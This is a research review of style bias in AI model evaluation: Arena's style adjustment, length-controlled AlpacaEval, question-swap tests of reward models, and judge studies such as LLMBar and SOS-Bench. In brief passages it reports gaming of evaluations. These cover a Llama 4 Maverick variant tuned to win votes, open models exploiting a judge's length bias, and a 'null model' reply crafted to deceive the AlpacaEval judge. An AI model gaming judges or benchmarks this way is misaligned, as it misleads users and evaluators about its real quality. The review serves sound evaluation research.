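Style adjustment has been the default on Arena's main board since May 2025. In August 2025, however, LMArena found that style affected votes differently when models could search the web, so it made the unadjusted ranking the default for those models. In May 2026, LMArena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. For each of these biases, the site added a term to the formula.

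### What a length coefficient of 0.2381 means

Chen and colleagues didn't state the unit of their length coefficient, γ, but their formula implies it. Because γ appears with ξ in the exponent of e, it is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds per standard deviation of relative length difference. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same unit in its formula and lists Arena's 2024 coefficients beside its own.

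Suppose two equally strong models give answers that differ only in length, by one standard deviation. With a length coefficient of 0.2381, the longer answer's odds of winning are e^0.2381, or about 1.27 to 1, which is a probability of 56%. One unit of ξ is about 174 rating points, so the extra length is worth 0.2381 × 174, or about 41 points.

For comparison, only 20 points separated Gemini 4 Carbon from Claude Opus 5.5 on the November 2026 board. Chen and colleagues don't say how large a standard deviation is, so readers can't convert the 41 points into a number of extra words. If a standard deviation were one third on the relative scale, the longer answer would be twice as long as the shorter one.

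The coefficient also depends on who is voting and on which models. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained their own version of the same base model, and people then compared the results. Voters chose the longer answer in 72% of the votes that picked a winner. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second. The list coefficient was 0.29 and then 0.22, many times Arena's 0.03. The margins of error are wide because the rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes. Still, in the first round, the adjustment cut the lead of NVIDIA's own version of the model over the best agent-trained one from 21 points to one.

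### The same idea for an LLM judge

Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies the method to an LLM judge. Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the judge's preference for model m over the baseline b on question x as

P(m beats b) = logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

where logistic(u) is 1/(1 + e^−u). The θ's are the models' strengths, d is the length difference in standard deviations, and γ_x is the difficulty of the question. The function tanh flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. To get the adjusted win rate, they set d to zero and averaged the predictions over the 805 questions. Unlike Arena, AlpacaEval gives every model its own length coefficient, φ_m, and fits each model separately, so adding a new model leaves the old scores alone.

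After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 41.9% with brief answers and 51.6% with detailed ones, which cut the gap between them from 41 points to 10. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The models that fell most were mostly open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

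The adjustment also raised the correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference this large could still have arisen by chance (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust for style, and its voters also liked long answers, so the higher correlation does not prove that the adjusted scores are closer to real ability. It suggests only that the judge had favored long answers more than Arena's voters did.

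### 137,293 French votes

The most detailed study of style and votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and its main analysis covered 116 models. It counted only the text on screen when the person voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

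Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. To measure variety, they calculated the share of distinct words in every run of 50 words and averaged the results. This average is almost unrelated to length, whereas the share of distinct words in a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, because more words repeat.

The table shows how much a model's odds of winning rise for each standard deviation of difference in a feature. The regression in the first column includes only that feature, the second adds the other formatting features, and the third includes all the variables. The third column uses the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

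| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | not reported | not included | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | not reported | not included | +16.8% |

The effects of lists in the last column and code blocks in the middle one are too small to distinguish from zero. The other effects mostly shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have headers, lists and bold text together, so the regression splits the shared effect among these features. The effects of bold text and vocabulary variety were the most robust to changes in the set-up, but neither decides many votes on its own. A 16.8% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 54%, equivalent to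 about 27 rating points, and an 11.0% increase raises it to 53%, or about 18 points. These figures can't be compared with Arena's coefficients because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between two answers instead of the relative difference.

Whether vocabulary variety is a matter of style is also debatable. An answer about contract law that uses the right legal terms will have a more varied vocabulary than a vague one, and a voter might prefer it for its content. The effect survived when the researchers removed common function words (+11.7%) or, to roughly exclude names, capitalised words (+13.3%), but these checks don't rule out that explanation.

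Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single question and by 3.1% when they had asked at least two. The effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen more of what a model can do. But people chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places and Mistral Large fell 33, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On 27 July 2026, Compar:IA's live board, which uses a narrower adjustment and a larger set of votes, ranked GPT-5.3 first with the adjustment and 47th without it.

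Prior expectations may make GPT-5.3 look more plausible at the top than in 47th place, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of capability that don't use arena votes. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven. On the broadest, an index from Epoch AI that covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The differences were within the margin of error, and the index didn't cover GPT-5.3, so this isn't good evidence that adjustment makes a ranking worse. But the correlations should have gone up if voters' taste for formatting had been hiding the models' real abilities.

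### Votes with accuracy in the formula

None of these regressions includes a measure of whether the answers were right. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) added one in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They took 128,317 English-language Arena votes from the summers of 2024 and 2025 and had a language model, GLM 5.2, score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Their formula also included thirteen features of the answer and a separate term for each of the 105 models, and it allowed for differences in people's tastes.

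Accuracy had the largest effect, mainly when voters compared bad answers with decent ones. If two answers came from the same model and had the same features, an average voter would choose one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but would choose a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer would win 60% of the time. So between two fairly good answers, extra length can affect the vote more than the remaining errors.

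How much accuracy counted depended on the question and the voter. It counted for less on the kinds of question where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. The model estimated that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, although that share depends on assuming that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Tastes in style varied too. About 46% of users disliked emoji and 42% preferred an answer without a table, while only 9% preferred shorter answers. A single coefficient for everyone, as on Arena, therefore averages over people who may want opposite things.

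GLM 5.2 graded accuracy without an answer key, so its scores could also reflect style. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, placed an estimated 81% of answers in the same broad accuracy band (low, middling or high) as GLM 5.2. This agreement is evidence against careless grading errors, but weaker evidence against stylistic preferences that both judges share.

### Other voters and other traits

Users of a rival leaderboard also tended to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a site that interrupts people's ordinary chats to offer a second model's answer beside the first. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and, unusually, loading time. These adjustments together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth,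 while GPT-5 Chat moved up to first.

People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved the answers, the adjustment would have lowered the model's rank partly for giving better answers.

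In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts care less about style than other evaluators do. They used 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. A language model noted which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The researchers then measured how closely the trait matched the evaluators' choices, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

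| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

All three groups favoured the same traits, the experts a little less strongly and the LLM judge a little more. Replacing the public with experts would therefore reduce the apparent preference for length without removing it. Experts may also be swayed by presentation, or the longer answers may often have been better, which experts would be well placed to notice. On a sample of Arena votes, Findeis and colleagues found that formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) matched the votes somewhat better than factual correctness (0.11). This measure gives a low score to any trait that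 rarely distinguishes two answers, and many pairs of answers don't differ clearly in correctness, so the apparent conflict with Fradkin and colleagues' result may not be real.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer who knows what voters like can train a model to provide it. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for public download while a different, experimental version was competing on Arena. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

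Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same questions and compared the answers. On their scale, the experimental version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italics, and 0.95 for sounding more enthusiastic, which means its answers differed from the public version's in these directions almost every time. The two models share a name and were presumably closely related, so this consistent difference is the closest thing on public record to a house style designed to win votes.

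Meta also had many chances to find out what worked. Singh and colleagues counted as many as 27 Meta models in private testing on Arena in one month before the launch. A developer that can publish only the best of many scores will look better even if its models are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky with its votes. Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better content and how much from a better-liked style.

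Chen and colleagues reported that adjusting for style, tone and emoji lowered the experimental Maverick's rank. The original four features would have accounted for its length and bold text but not its enthusiastic tone.

### Adjusting too much or too little

Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points, and A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer. Adjusting for length with Arena's 2025 coefficient subtracts about 41 points and leaves a lead of 19. If half of the length effect comes from longer answers containing more useful information, the adjustment should subtract only about 20 points, and A deserves a lead of about 40. But if A also has an unmeasured warm tone that adds 15 points, only 4 of the remaining 19 points reflect content. Both errors can occur together, and the votes alone aren't enough to measure either one.

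There are good reasons to suspect some over-adjustment. LMSYS gave the example of reasoning problems, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Fradkin and colleagues found that the link between a model's benchmark scores and its popularity fell by about half once they accounted for the features and accuracy of its answers. This is what we would expect if capable models won votes partly by writing more accurate and better-presented answers. An adjustment can also reward bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only some good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. An early version of their method attributed the losses to short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard against large length coefficients lowered it to 12.2%.

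Under-adjustment is just as likely, because counting headers and tokens misses humour, flattery and confidence. Even with a complete list of features, the more consistent a house style is, the harder it is to adjust for. If a model used the same warm tone in every answer, the regression could estimate the value of warmth only from other models' answers. If no other model varied its tone either, the whole effect would stay in ξ and look like ability.

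Large changes in rank can exaggerate the effect of style. On a crowded board, a few dozen points can span many ranks, so a modest preference for long answers can move a model a long way. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting sent Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th, but only 5.3% of all votes were between models whose order the adjustment reversed. After the full adjustment, the models' scores still had a correlation of 0.93 with the unadjusted scores. If style and ability were unrelated, the measured features would account for about 13% of the lasting differences between models, since 0.93² is about 0.87. Style and ability probably are related, because the preferred models also format more, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, some models can move dozens of places even when most of the differences between models lie outside the measured style.

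A ranking can also stay nearly the same when voters do care about style. If the leading models all wrote at about the same length and with the same formatting, every z would be close to zero, and the adjustment would change almost nothing, however much voters liked that style.

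## What do evaluators do when shown the wrong question or none?

A swap test needs no list of features, unlike style adjustment, which can remove only the features that someone thought to measure. The experimenter takes two answers to the same question, attaches both to a different question and checks whether the evaluator still prefers the same one. Suppose an evaluator prefers the longer of two SQL answers. If it still prefers that answer when the question is about tenancy law, the preference probably had little to do with the request for SQL. A question-blind evaluator, whose scores do not depend on the question, would give each answer the same score as before.

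### Preferences that survive a random question

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training that uses reward models.) They took pairs of answers from two datasets used in the model's training and measured the gap between the two answers' scores, first with the original question and then with random questions from the same dataset. Each gap varied with the random question but stayed centred on its original value.

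Pairwise training can produce a reward model that ignores the question. A reward model trained with Bradley–Terry learns to score the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one, and the training error depends only on the gap between the two scores. The error falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 at a gap of 2. If the answer with more headings usually wins, the model can reduce its error by rewarding headings without using the question. Training does little to correct this, because each pair of answers in a typical dataset appears with only one question and rarely appears again with a question that would reverse the preference.

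Mao and colleagues trained a small reward model on data in which the longer answer was preferred in 80% of pairs. The question-independent part of the model's preferences favoured long answers, and it grew much faster than the question-dependent part.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

Mao and colleagues call these two parts the prompt-free and prompt-related reward. If Δ(q) is the gap between two answers' scores under question q, they write

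Δ(q) = F + R(q)

F is the prompt-free gap, which is the same under every question, and R(q) is the prompt-related gap. They choose F so that R(q), taken alone, favours neither answer on average:

average over questions of 1 / (1 + e^−(Δ(q) − F)) = 1/2

Suppose answer A leads answer B by 3 points under their own question and by 1 point under another, and the two questions have equal weight. F is then 2, because subtracting 2 from each lead leaves gaps of +1 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 that average to 0.5. Of A's 3-point lead under their own question, 2 points come from the answers alone and 1 comes from how well they suit that question.

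Averaging the gaps directly would also give 2 here, but it can be very misleading. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one answer leads by a million points on one question in a thousand and trails by one point on all the others. Its average lead is about 999 points, although it loses on 99.9% of the questions. Converting each gap to a probability first prevents a single question from dominating the result.

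The split also depends on how much weight the analyst gives each question, so a large prompt-free gap is partly a result of that choice. For most datasets, Mao and colleagues cannot calculate how likely each question was to produce the two answers, so they give the original question a fixed weight and divide the rest among random ones. If the original question had 80% of the weight in the example above, F would rise to about 2.7. If it had all the weight, F would be 3, and the whole preference would count as prompt-free.

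The distinction was still useful in training. When Mao and colleagues concentrated training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps, an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 72% to 82% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better answer. This suggests that ordinary training had taught the model preferences that did not carry over well to new questions.

### When both scores fall together

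An evaluator shown the wrong question can score both answers much lower and still prefer the same one. Suppose two answers score 5 and 3 under their own question. If they score 2 and 0 under a wrong one, both have lost three points, but the gap is still 2. If they both score 1, the preference has disappeared. A full swap test should therefore measure both how far the scores fall and how much of the gap remains.

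*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) provides evidence on both cases for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paper is mainly about selecting good training data, but it also reports how the models scored answers when the original question was replaced in several ways. The answers came from HelpSteer2, which has two per question, and HelpSteer, which has four, and people had rated all of them for helpfulness.

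Most scores fell substantially when evaluators were shown the wrong question. The table shows the average fall on HelpSteer2, in standard deviations of the original scores. Tulu 3 has its own column because its scores fell much less than the others'.

| Replacement question | Five reward models | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.16 to 3.65 | 1.09 |
| Random, but of similar length | 3.14 to 3.65 | 1.06 |
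| Similar in wording | 2.94 to 3.38 | 1.19 |
| Similar in meaning | 2.93 to 3.31 | 1.16 |
| Related, but asking for something else | 1.77 to 2.55 | 1.08 |

Rewording the original question changed the scores the models gave by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so the scores depended far more on what the question asked than on how it was phrased. In 88% to 99% of cases, an answer scored higher under its own question than under any of four random ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every answer with the same stock reply, this share fell to about 20%. The penalty for a wrong question therefore came from the mismatch between question and answer, not from some questions getting higher scores than others.

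The training method made some difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same small base model in two ways on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. A random question lowered scores by 2.00 standard deviations after Bradley–Terry training, which uses pairwise preferences, and by 2.75 after training to predict each answer's human rating. But two of the five released models with large penalties had also learned from pairwise preferences, so pairwise training does not by itself make a reward model ignore the question.

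To check whether the models still preferred the same answers despite these penalties, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared answers to the same question and estimated how much a model's score rose with the human rating. The next table shows how many standard deviations the score rose for each one-standard-deviation increase in the rating. The ratings always refer to the original question.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2, own question | HelpSteer2, random question | HelpSteer, own question | HelpSteer, random question |
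|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

On HelpSteer2, Tulu 3 kept about three quarters of its preference for the better-rated answers, while the other five kept a third or less. On HelpSteer, three of the models reversed their preference and scored the better-rated answers lower. One possible reason is that a good answer is specific to its question, so it looks more out of place under another question than a vague answer does.

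Several things could explain why this is quite different from what Mao and colleagues found. They tested a different reward model, using answers from its training data. Training had pushed the scores of those pairs apart, so the model may have partly memorised which answer won. They also measured the whole gap in scores, whereas the table covers only the part that agrees with human ratings. A bias toward long answers could survive the swap without appearing in the table if length had little to do with the ratings.

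### No question at all

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every question with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." With the real questions on HelpSteer, reward models' average scores for the answers to each question correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 across models. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores contained almost no information about which questions had received good answers. Part of the drop may have occurred because the input was unusual, since reward models are rarely given a page of SQL as a reply to "Please respond."

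That correlation compares answers to different questions, but models on a leaderboard normally answer the same ones. Preferences between answers to the same question therefore matter more, and these also weakened. Under the fixed instruction, all six reward models kept less than half of their preference for the better-rated answers on HelpSteer, and in three of them the preference fell below zero.

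If each model answers a different set of questions, differences in score between questions affect the ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five small language models different mixes of questions in 20 trials and ranked them by average reward. With four of the twelve reward models they tried, the order always matched the order on the full set of questions. With the reward model DPA, it differed in 12 of the 20 trials.

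The Poolwise experiments also included three open LLM judges, which rated one HelpSteer answer at a time from 1 to 5. Their ratings fell by 2.06 to 2.92 standard deviations when the answer was paired with a random question. In 86% to 96% of cases, they rated an answer higher under its own question than under any of the four random ones. These judges clearly used the question, at least to check that the answer was relevant.

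The evidence on two current judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, is less useful because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report no results for them under wrong questions. They report only the share of score variance that lay between questions rather than between answers to the same question. On HelpSteer, this share was 0.60 for Sonnet with the real questions and 0.61 with the fixed instruction. For Haiku, it was 0.55 and 0.61.

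We cannot tell from the steady share whether the Claude judges used the question. The share was just as steady for the Skywork V2 reward model, at 0.56 and 0.61, even though a random question lowered that model's HelpSteer scores by 3.45 standard deviations. Its average scores for each question under the two conditions correlated at only 0.11, so different questions scored highest. The share can stay steady because answers to the same question resemble one another and tend to get similar scores even when the evaluator cannot see the question.

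### The same answer to every question

Another way to test an evaluator is to keep the answer fixed and vary the questions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" on AlpacaEval 2.0 that gave the same irrelevant answer to all 805 questions. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified result from a real model. The judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, now long out of date.

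Zheng and colleagues designed the answer to deceive, so this result shows that someone could deliberately mislead the judge, but not that ordinary rankings arise in the same way. Their constant replies that were merely meant to sound persuasive had win rates below 1%, so the judge was not rewarding self-praise regardless of the question. However, those replies contained almost no information, so a judge that ignored the question but cared about content would have rejected them too. An accurate, well-written answer to a different question would have been a better test of whether the judge checked for relevance.

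### Identical and equivalent answers

An evaluator that sees the same answer twice should call it a tie, whatever the question. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges do this. Dark current is the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The study used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a later version of the test mentioned above, and four judges, each given neutral and strict instructions. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge never preferred one copy to the other. In the eighth, gpt-oss-120b with neutral instructions, it did so twice. Even with no errors in 102 items, the true error rate could be as high as 2.9% at 95% confidence.

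A judge could pass this test by calling everything a tie, so Usami and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which the dataset labelled one answer as better. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 82% of these comparisons with the neutral instructions and 59% with the strict ones, mainly because its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204.

Passing the identical-answer test is little evidence about house style, because two copies of an answer have the same style. Pairs that differ in wording but not in merit are more informative. In an earlier experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements on a checklist. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had both called every non-blank identical pair a tie, picked a winner in nearly every comparison of these 60 pairs.

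Much of this came from the order of the answers. Llama chose the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen did so for 32, but for another 27 it chose the same answer in both orders. A consistent preference for one style could explain those 27, but so could differences in quality that the checklist missed.

Judges did much better with computer code. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of short programs that worked differently inside but gave the same output for every permitted input, which they confirmed by running every input. Three newer judges called all 96 pairs a tie, whichever program came first. They also reliably preferred a correct program to a faulty one. The programs were simple, and the instructions told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency, so we can't assume that a judge would be as strict about an essay or a letter.

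### From swapped questions to leaderboards

Swapping in a random question is hard to interpret mainly because both answers fail to address it, so there is no right preference. A reward model must score each answer and has no option to reject both. Any remaining gap between the scores could therefore come from a preference for style, sensitivity to accuracy or simply the lack of a better basis for choosing.

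Swapping the question gives a clearer result when the new question should reverse the preference. If a user adds a request for the shortest possible answer, an evaluator that preferred the longer of two good answers should now prefer the shorter one. Mao and colleagues added examples like this to a small reward model's training data. They copied some of the original pairs and included the copies alongside the originals, with a request for a very short or very long answer chosen so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. A model could learn both versions only by using the question. With ordinary training, the model instead came to favour the originally rejected answers regardless of the question, and its average score on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. Concentrating training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps raised the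 average to 51.6%.

LLM judges can also have trouble when the better answer depends on details of the question. In a later test with 485 items, Usami and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B chose the labelled answer in 86% of comparisons with neutral judge instructions. On items that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, this fell to 59%, and to 38% with the strict judge instructions, counting ties as failures. The judge may have read the question's instructions but failed to check properly whether the answers followed them. This is different from ignoring the question, but it could leave style just as free to influence the choice.

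Reward models are also imperfect stand-ins for the judges on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which read the question and both answers together. Mao and colleagues suggest that reading them together may reduce prompt-free preferences. Ratings from the three open judges in *Poolwise* support the idea that LLM judges notice irrelevant answers, but those judges rated answers one at a time. Neither study reranked a leaderboard's models after swapping the questions, which would be the most direct test of whether a ranking depends on them.

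The results apply even less well to Arena, where visitors write the questions themselves. Someone who has just asked for an SQL query to find certain customers would notice if they got an essay on photosynthesis, and they can vote that both answers are bad. Arena's voters are therefore unlikely to ignore the question as QRM-Llama3-8B appeared to. But the same visitor may be unable to tell which of two relevant queries would return the right customers, and could still choose the one with the clearer layout.

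## When style and correctness conflict, which do evaluators reward?

Ordinary leaderboard votes seldom present a clear choice between style and correctness, such as between a working SQL query with no explanation and a neatly formatted one that returns the wrong customers. Researchers therefore build pairs of answers in which they control the differences. Pairs with the same content in two styles show whether an evaluator prefers one style. To learn what the evaluator would give up for that style, researchers have to make the better-presented answer worse in some other way.

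### The same content in two styles

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 on 375 controlled pairs of answers. In 50 of them, one answer used markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie, which was the right verdict. The style score in the table is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference. The length score is calculated the same way for 50 pairs in which one answer padded the other without adding facts, typically from about 64 words to 178.

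| Evaluator | Style score | Chose markdown in a sample of 30 pairs | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 |
| Two people | not tested | 57% | not tested |

The two people, one of whom was Soumik, agreed with each other on only 53% of the 30 pairs, so the choice was close to a coin toss for them, but not for four of the judges. Even Llama, which called about a quarter of these pairs ties, chose prose only 3% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between the people and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 40 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 13.

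The judges differed in their style preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown but slightly preferred shorter answers, while Llama favoured both markdown and padding. A model with a long-winded house style would therefore do better under some judges than others. All five also rewarded useful length, choosing the complete version 88% to 100% of the time when Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length.

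*AI is Misled by GenAI* (Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, 2025) compared seven language models with 30 people on a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an object. Four automatic measures rated the models' answers as more original, by a median of 1.46 standard deviations. When the researchers made the models' answers less wordy while keeping the core ideas, the lead fell to 0.80, so wording accounted for almost half of it. The scorers were specialised tools, not chatbots acting as judges, and two of them measured distance in meaning between texts, which extra words may affect directly. But the result fits the earlier finding by Haase and colleagues that longer ideas tended to get higher originality scores.

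None of these experiments made evaluators choose between style and correctness. When two answers are equally good, preferring the better-formatted one is at worst a questionable way to break a tie.

### A polished answer that misses the request

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test that makes LLM judges choose between style and correctness. It contains 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the user's instructions and the other does not. In 319 of the pairs, the researchers tried to make the wrong answer look better.

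In their main method, the researchers paired an instruction with a closely related one that asked for something different. A weak model answered the first instruction, and a stronger source, usually a better model, answered the second. The judge then saw the first instruction with both answers and had to choose between a plain answer that followed it and a polished one that didn't. The researchers discarded any pair that most ChatGPT-based verdicts got right, then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

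On these adversarial pairs, GPT-4 chose the right answer 73% of the time with simple judge instructions. Adding general rules, such as prioritizing honest execution of the instruction, raised this to 81%, and the best combination of techniques reached 83%. Two experts agreed with each other on 57 of 60 such pairs (95%). Three models trained on preferences scored only 31% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 64% to 70% on the 100 ordinary pairs, so they were not choosing at random but favored something about the polished answers in the adversarial pairs.

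Soumik gave 200 LLMBar pairs to the five newer judges. They scored 67% to 84% with simple instructions and 71% to 87% when they had to reason step by step first. In 2023, GPT-4 scored about 77% on the full set with its simplest instructions and about 87% with its best, when each group of pairs is weighted by its size. The 2025 judges were therefore not clearly better, but the comparison is rough because they could call a tie, which counted as a mistake, and the 200 pairs may have had a different mix of difficulty. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

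The effect of asking a judge to reason seems to have changed. In 2023, asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 81% to 77%, because its reasoning often led it to pick the more polished answer. In Soumik's test, the same kind of request raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% and lowered its style score on the markdown pairs from 0.68 to 0.49.

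### SOS-Bench and the price of a factual error

Answers written to mislead are rarer on a real leaderboard than in LLMBar. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary judge preferences track anything an answer key can confirm. They combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. About 129,000 of the questions are on safety, 22,550 on knowledge and only 740 on instruction following.

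The researchers compared versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model, trained on different datasets. The table shows their scores before and after further training with DPO, a common method for training on preferences. A version of GPT-4 judged the Arena-Hard responses.

| First training dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
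| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Preference training more than doubled two of the Arena-Hard scores, while knowledge scores fell slightly in all three models. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Even before this training, the Magpie model led the Tulu model on Arena-Hard by 18.0 to 4.3, although it scored lower on all three parts of SOS-Bench. The judge may have been rewarding a skill that SOS-Bench doesn't measure, such as writing a useful reply. But a lead on Arena-Hard did not guarantee more knowledge or safer behaviour.

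Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of answer-key tests. Arena's human votes correlated with them at 0.65 and 0.68. LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at 0.94, and the two preference boards, Arena-Hard and Arena, at 0.81. The correlations between the boards and the answer-key tests fall between the earlier worked example's figures for a board that mostly reflects ability and one that mostly reflects style. But with eight models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so these correlations are too imprecise to show how much the boards reflect each.

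*Style Outweighs Substance* also tested prompt invariance directly, by replacing Arena-Hard's questions with ones from popular non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, and using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The order of the models barely changed. Changing the baseline model or the judge instructions had a larger effect. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the scores depend little on the subject. That fits the results, but the better models may simply have been better at history too. Such stability also isn't guaranteed, since Li and colleagues found much lower agreement with Arena when they used random questions instead of selected ones.

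In a more telling experiment, the researchers damaged the answers of their top-scoring small model. They made one kind of change to every answer and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score the model lost, again with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text made as short as possible | 63% |
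| Sarcastic, jeering tone | 96% |

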